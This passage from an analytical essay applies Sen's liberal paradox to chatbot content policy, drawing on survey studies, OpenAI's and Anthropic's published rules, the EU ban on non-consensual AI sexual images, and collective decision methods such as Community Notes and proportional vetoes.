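The same data do show that people care how a chatbot answers questions they would not ask it themselves. Participants rated how likely they were to ask a chatbot each question and how important it was to answer it well. In 7,533 of the 18,384 cases, or 41%, they were "not at all likely" to ask the question. They considered a good answer unimportant in only 1,713 cases. Even if all 1,713 were among the 7,533, participants would still have considered a good answer at least somewhat important in 77% of the cases where they were not at all likely to ask.

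That figure is high for questions that only other people would ask, but OpenAI chose the questions because they were contentious. The figure also covers many kinds of concern, and some, such as wanting strangers to get what they want, don't produce Sen's conflict. For example, a participant who would never ask about vaccines may want those who do to get correct information, and the people asking presumably want that too.

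In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) looked at the reasons behind such judgements. After ranking the answers, participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. In one case, an imaginary parent wants help talking to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The shortlist of highly rated criteria included affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. The parent had not asked for this and, depending on the family's beliefs, might not want it.

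This is closer to a nosy preference, because participants were saying what a stranger should hear on a matter the stranger might regard as private. But the child also has an interest in how that conversation goes, so the matter may not be the parent's alone. In another case, about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to point out the drawbacks for women. Some participants seem to have wanted to give the user what they asked for, while others wanted to add something the user might need to know.

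A scale from −10 to +10 could in principle measure whether P minds L reading the book more than reading it himself. However, participants rated each criterion once, for an imaginary user, and never compared that user's answer with one they would receive themselves.

### Who finds an answer offensive

P and L disagree only about who should have the disputed story, but real people often disagree about what an AI's answer is like. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five of a model's answers to prompts related to gender. They chose a model without safety filtering so that participants would see a wide range of possible problems. Participants rated each answer on five-point scales for five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness,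 sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness.

At least two people rated each answer, and they disagreed in about 85% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27–28% more sensitive and emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Liberals and conservatives didn't differ significantly in their toxicity ratings, so the results don't suggest that either side takes offence more easily.

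People within the same group also disagreed a good deal. Ali and colleagues found agreement about toxicity of between 0.33 and 0.44 within the groups they examined, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. So a developer who knew only that L was a liberal woman would know little about what she finds offensive.

These disagreements affect people who took no part in the ratings. When Ali and colleagues trained models on women's ratings, the models did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings did 5 points better on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. How the ratings were combined made a larger difference, since keeping everyone's ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than following the majority did.

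None of this shows that the participants were nosy. A woman who rates an answer as toxic may be reporting how it struck her, with no view about whether a man who disagrees should be allowed to read it. Her rating affects what he reads only if a developer trains a shared model on it, as in the Pell Grant example.

### Interfering with other people's choices

Experiments can go further than surveys by letting people restrict what somebody else chooses. *Paternalism in Groups* (2023) reports experiments in which participants decided, alone or in a group, whether to intervene in another person's choice. Groups proposed fewer interventions than individuals made. Even the groups' first proposals included significantly fewer interventions, so group discussion doesn't explain the difference. Many people who would intervene when deciding alone seem reluctant to suggest it in front of others.

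People usually answer surveys alone, so their answers may show more willingness to restrict others than they would admit to in a group. Annotators who compare an AI's answers by themselves might likewise be stricter than they would be in a meeting. But this is a guess, since people may feel differently about restricting a stranger's choice in an experiment than about marking one answer as better than another.

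Economists have also studied Sen's paradox itself experimentally. Dave, Dodds and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Social Choice*, examined how nosy preferences affect efficiency and linked the paradox to the *battle of the sexes*, a standard game in which two people would rather do the same thing than different things, but each has a different favourite. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither player gains by breaking an agreement.

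Experimenters can create nosy preferences by paying each participant according to what the other receives. They can then observe whether P and L trade, whether they keep their word, and how often they end up with an outcome that both like less than another they could have reached. The results would be useful evidence about the remedies Gibbard and others proposed, but they wouldn't show how many people have such preferences without being paid.

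No respondent in the AI surveys had to choose between their own exposure and somebody else's, so we can't tell from the surveys whether the users of any AI system have preferences like P's and L's. L's preferences are probably the rarer of the two. The people who complain about guardrails want to use an AI freely themselves, which doesn't mean they would prefer that a reluctant stranger have that access instead.

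Researchers could easily find out by asking a few thousand users whether they want explicit fiction, then having each choose whether an explicit story goes to them or to a user with the opposite taste. Participants would have to agree in advance that they might receive something they don't want, and the researchers would have to deliver some of the stories. From the share of unwilling readers who choose themselves and the share of willing readers who choose the other person, researchers could estimate how often two users of the same chatbot are in Sen's position, without having to find a real P and L who know each other.

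## Who should decide what an AI may show, each user or everyone together?

Nobody knows how many users have preferences like P's and L's, but a company that runs a chatbot still has to decide what the chatbot will write for them. The company can apply one rule to everybody, let each user choose, or set limits for everybody and let users choose within them. Sen's theorem implies that each of these arrangements violates at least one of his conditions.

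### What each arrangement gives up

Under one rule for all, the company settles the matter itself, for example by refusing to write explicit fiction for anyone. Neither P nor L is then decisive over anything, so this arrangement gives up minimal liberalism. (Writing it for any adult who asks would be per-user control.)

Giving up liberty doesn't guarantee that the Pareto condition will be met. Suppose P and L each wanted the other to have whatever the other wanted. Both would most prefer that only L get stories, but a company that treated them alike would have to give stories to both or neither, and both people would like either outcome less.

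Per-user control protects both people's liberty but gives up the Pareto condition. Under the preferences in Sen's example, P leaves his switch off and L turns hers on, though both would prefer that P, rather than L, had the stories.

In the third arrangement, the company might refuse to make sexual images of real people for anyone but let adults decide about explicit fiction. The theorem still applies, because these limits only remove some alternatives, and people can still have any preferences about the rest. The limits allow explicit fiction, so all three of Sen's alternatives are still available. P and L keep their switches and set them as before, and both would still prefer the reverse of the result.

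| Arrangement | Result with Sen's preferences | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all: no explicit fiction | Nobody gets stories | Minimal liberalism, and on some profiles the Pareto condition too |
| Per-user control | Only L gets stories | Pareto condition |
| Common limits with user choice inside them | Only L gets stories, if the limits allow them | Pareto condition |

The company could stop this conflict by moving explicit fiction outside the limits, but P and L might then have the same conflict about horror stories. The theorem still applies as long as at least two people have a protected choice. None of the arrangements gives up unrestricted domain, because a company can't choose what its users will want.

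### What OpenAI and Anthropic leave to their users

Both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish rules of the third kind. In its *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is "safe and feasible". The document separates root-level rules from defaults, which can be overridden by users or by developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models.

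According to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the Model Spec ranked OpenAI's rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. The only content it prohibited outright was sexual content involving minors, and it allowed erotica and gore in appropriate contexts.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has similar layers. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, businesses adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users adjust it further where the business allows. A few hard constraints, such as never producing sexual material about children, apply regardless of instructions. Businesses may restrict what Claude does for their customers but may not turn it against those customers' basic interests.

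Under both sets of rules, L's choice depends partly on what a business allows. A homework app can refuse to write explicit fiction even if the model's maker would permit it, so L isn't decisive over her own reading there. Few people think a school library violates their liberty by not stocking erotica, and the app's refusal seems similarly unobjectionable as long as L can use another app.

OpenAI has been slower to offer this choice in ChatGPT than its principles might suggest. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let verified adults ask for erotica. OpenAI first planned the change for December 2025 and later for early 2026, according to Republic World's *What Is ChatGPT's 'Erotic Mode'*. It then postponed the change to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users", but said it still believed in "treating adults like adults",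 according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*.

By the spring of 2026 the company had put the plan on indefinite hold. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, reports that one senior executive had spoken out against it and that investors were worried. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in a Brazilian newspaper, reports that in September 2026 there was still no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. Nearly the same rule on explicit fiction therefore still applies to all ChatGPT users.

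OpenAI's stated reason concerns how many users would benefit, which sounds like majority rule. But a company that declines to build a feature interferes with L less than a majority that forbids her to use it. She can still use a competitor's chatbot, such as xAI's Grok, which has a "Spicy" mode. This argument is weaker if only a few companies offer capable chatbots and they all make the same decision.

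Letting adults choose also requires the company to know who is an adult. In December 2025 OpenAI added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, described in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Since January 2026 it has been introducing software that guesses a user's age, and Tom's Guide notes complaints from adults whom the software took for teenagers. Those adults lost choices that the rules were supposed to leave them. Checking identity documents would reduce such mistakes, but L would then have to identify herself to a company to read something in private.

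### When the picture shows a real person

The characters in L's novel are invented. Suppose instead that she asks for a realistic sexual image of a colleague, T. T's objection is about an image of her own body, so it isn't a nosy preference. Like the stranger whose address L wanted, T has a claim that doesn't depend on what P thinks. If T agreed to the image, P's disapproval would give him no more say than he had over the novel.

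T claims a right of refusal. If she refuses, nobody may make the image, but her consent doesn't oblige L to make it. This is like the weaker, one-directional form of decisiveness that was enough for Sen's proof.

European law now takes a similar view. An amendment to the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that produce realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The ban doesn't cover nude material that doesn't depict identifiable people, or cartoonish depictions. AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026) had welcomed a ban but asked that it not extend to people who don't exist.

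A company that supplies an AI system breaks the law if the system is meant to produce such images, or if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get them from it and the company hasn't taken reasonable and adequate precautions. A general image generator can therefore stay on the market, but its maker has to install safeguards and correct misuse that it observes.

It is less clear whether the ban applies to L. Tech Policy Press, in *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, described it as barring users from intentionally creating such content. But the final text forbids use by a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude purely personal, non-professional use, so other laws may determine whether L can create it. The ban concerns images, video, audio and "similar material", so it probably doesn't cover a written story about T, though T might mind the story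 almost as much.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into nude images, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). That day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about the apps. Breaches can cost up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

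The demand for a ban grew after users of the social network X used Grok to undress real people in photographs without their knowledge. Eunews cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of 3 million sexually explicit images.

The same amendment bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, even if it is wholly synthetic. The legislators cite the risk of normalising and perpetuating sexual violence against children. They can't rely on the consent of a depicted person, because there may be no such person. Like T's claim, their reason would still hold if P stopped minding, but it depends on what the material leads people to do.

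### Common limits or individual choice?

P can avoid explicit stories by leaving his switch off, but T can't prevent a sexual image of herself by changing her own settings. Per-user control protects people only from what they would receive themselves. Common limits can also protect people who never use the system, and justifying them doesn't require judging L's tastes.

Limits may help users too. Someone in despair might want to turn off an AI's self-harm safeguards when they are most needed, and be glad the next day that this wasn't possible. People who know this about themselves could reasonably want a limit that they can't lift at such times.

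Another argument for limits is that a common limit could prevent an outcome that everyone likes less. If P is right to fear what millions of explicit stories would do to the shared culture, everyone might prefer that everyone read fewer, but nobody would have a reason to cut back alone. A single published rule is also easier for outsiders to test and argue about than a million private settings.

The first argument for user choice is that L knows why she wants this story, while whoever sets a limit has to judge a whole kind of content. The same explicit scene may be entertainment for her, research for a novelist, and a way for a survivor of abuse to write about what happened. A limit that stops the worst uses will usually stop some of the good ones too. Some survey respondents complained about this after an AI wrongly flagged their fiction.

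Users' mistakes are also often easier to correct. If L regrets turning her switch on, she can turn it off, but a mistaken limit affects everyone, and the people it makes worse off may be too few or too embarrassed to get it changed. A mistaken limit is also harder to discover, because nobody can study the effects of stories that the AI isn't allowed to show.

Whoever sets the limits may ban things they merely dislike, perhaps sincerely believing them harmful. British prosecutors thought *Lady Chatterley's Lover* would deprave its readers, but students now study it for exams. When a handful of companies supply most chatbots, their rules can have nearly the effect of law, though nobody voted for them.

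Much depends on who is harmed if the chatbot provides something it shouldn't. With an image of T or instructions for a bomb, the harm falls on other people, so limits that apply to everyone are hard to oppose. With explicit fiction, any harm falls mainly on an adult user who can change her mind, so the case for user choice seems stronger unless there is good evidence of wider harm.

### Agreement between opposed camps

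If some limits have to be common, people still need a way to set them. A bare majority could impose its tastes on everyone else, so one alternative is to look for agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, does this on a large scale. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (½) or not helpful (0). The system then fits this model to the ratings:

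predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is a baseline, and i(rater) shows how generous a rater generally is. The two f terms describe viewpoints, which the system infers from who agrees with whom. If a rater and a note have f terms with the same sign, the model predicts a higher rating, and if the signs differ, a lower one. The term i(note) is the helpfulness that a shared viewpoint doesn't explain. According to X's documentation, a note generally needs an i(note) of at least 0.40 to appear under the post.

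For example, suppose 80 raters belong to one camp, with f = 1, and 20 to the other, with f = −1. All 100 raters are equally generous, and the baseline is 0.3.

| Note | Larger camp: rated helpful | Smaller camp: rated helpful | All raters | i(note) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.20 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.45 |

Note A gets more votes, but only B appears. With two camps like these, i(note) is the midpoint between the camps' averages minus the baseline, so the smaller camp counts as much as the larger one. (The real system also penalises large values when it fits the model, which this example leaves out.)

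The notes that get published seem to be good. Allen and colleagues, in *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* (2024), found that about 97% of the notes they sampled were accurate. Slaughter and colleagues, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), estimated that a note cuts later reposts by a little under half. The reduction over a post's whole life was only a little over a tenth, because notes often appear after most of the reposting has happened.

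Many useful notes never appear. For *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. On 74% of the posts, X hadn't shown those notes to all users.

When the camps disagree about a note, X doesn't show it, which is a natural default for a fact-check. A content rule has no obvious default. If people rate the proposal "refuse explicit fiction" and the camps split, the proposal fails and L gets her story. If they rate "write explicit fiction for adults who ask" and the camps split, that proposal also fails and L doesn't get her story. Whoever words the proposal could therefore settle the dispute before the rating starts.

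This approach also gives no special protection to personal choices. Suppose everyone in the cautious camp shares P's ranking and everyone in the permissive camp shares L's. If the company asks whether P should get the story rather than L, both camps will say yes. The proposal would then score very well even though P doesn't want the story and L does.

### Collective consent and minority vetoes

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how society should set limits. Each person ranks the options and marks which ones they find acceptable. A method then picks the options society consents to, which may be all of them or none.

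The simplest method is an approval threshold, which allows every option that at least a fixed share of people accept. Dong and colleagues prove that only threshold methods judge each option independently of the others while meeting a few basic requirements of fairness and consistency. But a threshold can't distinguish mild, scattered disapproval from strong disapproval by a united minority.

Groups therefore get a veto in proportion to their size. A group can block an option if the group's share of the population and the share of options that all its members prefer to that one add up to more than 1. Roughly, 30% of the people can block the 30% of options they like least, provided they agree on which those are.

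Suppose ten people decide which of five things a chatbot may put in fiction: swearing, drug use, graphic fights, explicit sex, and explicit sex combined with violence. Seven accept all five. The other three people accept only the first three things, and rank explicit sex fourth and explicit sex combined with violence last. A majority threshold would allow all five.

| Option | Share of options that the three prefer | Proportional veto | Approval-weighted veto |
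|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit sex | 3/5 | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, allowed | 0.43 + 0.6 = 1.03, blocked |
| Explicit sex with violence | 4/5 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, blocked | 0.43 + 0.8 = 1.23, blocked |

The last column shows Dong and colleagues' preferred method, the *Approval-Weighted Veto Core*. It divides the size of the group by the number of people who accept the option instead of by the whole population, which here gives 3/7, or about 0.43. Small groups gain little from the change, but an option that fewer than half of the people accept can never pass.

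The outcome depends on which options are on the list. If the ten people also considered five harmless topics such as gardening, the three would prefer eight of the ten options to explicit sex. Their total under the proportional veto would rise to 1.1, and they could block explicit sex even though nobody's opinion of it had changed.

Dong and colleagues also suggest withholding consent from an option when a decisively better one exists. For example, if everyone accepts some options, society should consent only to those. This makes sense for four rival answers to the same question, but less sense for this list, since everyone accepting swearing is no reason to forbid sex scenes.

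They tested the methods on five datasets. The last column of the next table shows how many times a majority threshold allowed something that a minority could have blocked with a proportional veto.

| Dataset | What people judged | Cases | Minority overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | Four AI answers to an ethical prompt | 319 | 50 |
| Synthetic | Five options, with computer-generated preferences | 600 | 115 |
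| Political | Candidates in real elections | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney Exchange | Possible recipients of a kidney | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | Policies for self-driving cars | 60 | 0 |

Majority approval overrode a group with a valid veto in about one CoVal case in six. With four AI answers, for example, a group needs more than a quarter of the people to block the answer it likes least. The proportional veto had the opposite weakness. In 52 of the CoVal cases, and in every case from the elections, the kidney survey and the Moral Machine, it allowed options that fewer than half of the people accepted. The approval-weighted veto never made either mistake. This had already been proved, but the data also show that the other methods fail often enough to matter.

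The evidence is limited because the researchers calculated the votes in the kidney and self-driving datasets from estimates of what people value. They also assumed that people vote honestly, though a group might falsely rank an option lower to block it.

### How a group's veto differs from a person's right

A proportional veto protects people whom the majority would outvote, so it might seem to give P and L what Sen wanted for them. We can test this on the four outcomes that are possible when both can have explicit stories. From best to worst, P ranks them "nobody, only P, only L, both" and L ranks them "both, only P, only L, nobody". Suppose each accepts their top two.

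Each is half of the population and prefers three of the four outcomes to the worst one, and these two fractions add up to 1.25. So P can block "both" and L can block "nobody". Together they can also block "only L", since both prefer "only P". That leaves "only P", in which P gets stories he doesn't want and L, who wants them, gets none. The veto protects each of them from the outcome they like least but gives neither any control over their own reading.

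A veto of this kind also shrinks as the population grows. A single person can block something only if there are more options than people. If a million users each have a switch, there are vastly more than a million possible outcomes, but L could block only about a millionth of them. Her switch is off in half of all outcomes, and if she wanted stories, a right to decide about her own reading would exclude that entire half, however many other users there were.

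A veto can only remove options, so the three cautious people in the group of ten can stop the chatbot from writing explicit fiction for the other seven, but the seven can't use their vetoes to get it back. This may be fair if all ten share a screen. If each has a separate account, the three could leave their own switches off instead.

T needs a right as well. Suppose she is one of the ten, the five options include a sexual image of her, and the other nine accept it. Her total is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 under the proportional veto and about 0.91 under the approval-weighted veto, so she can't block the image under either. Requiring her consent would let her block it alone. The ten people could sensibly use a veto to decide how violent a story should be when the user hasn't said, but a company that wants to protect T's image and L's reading has to take both off the list before anyone votes.
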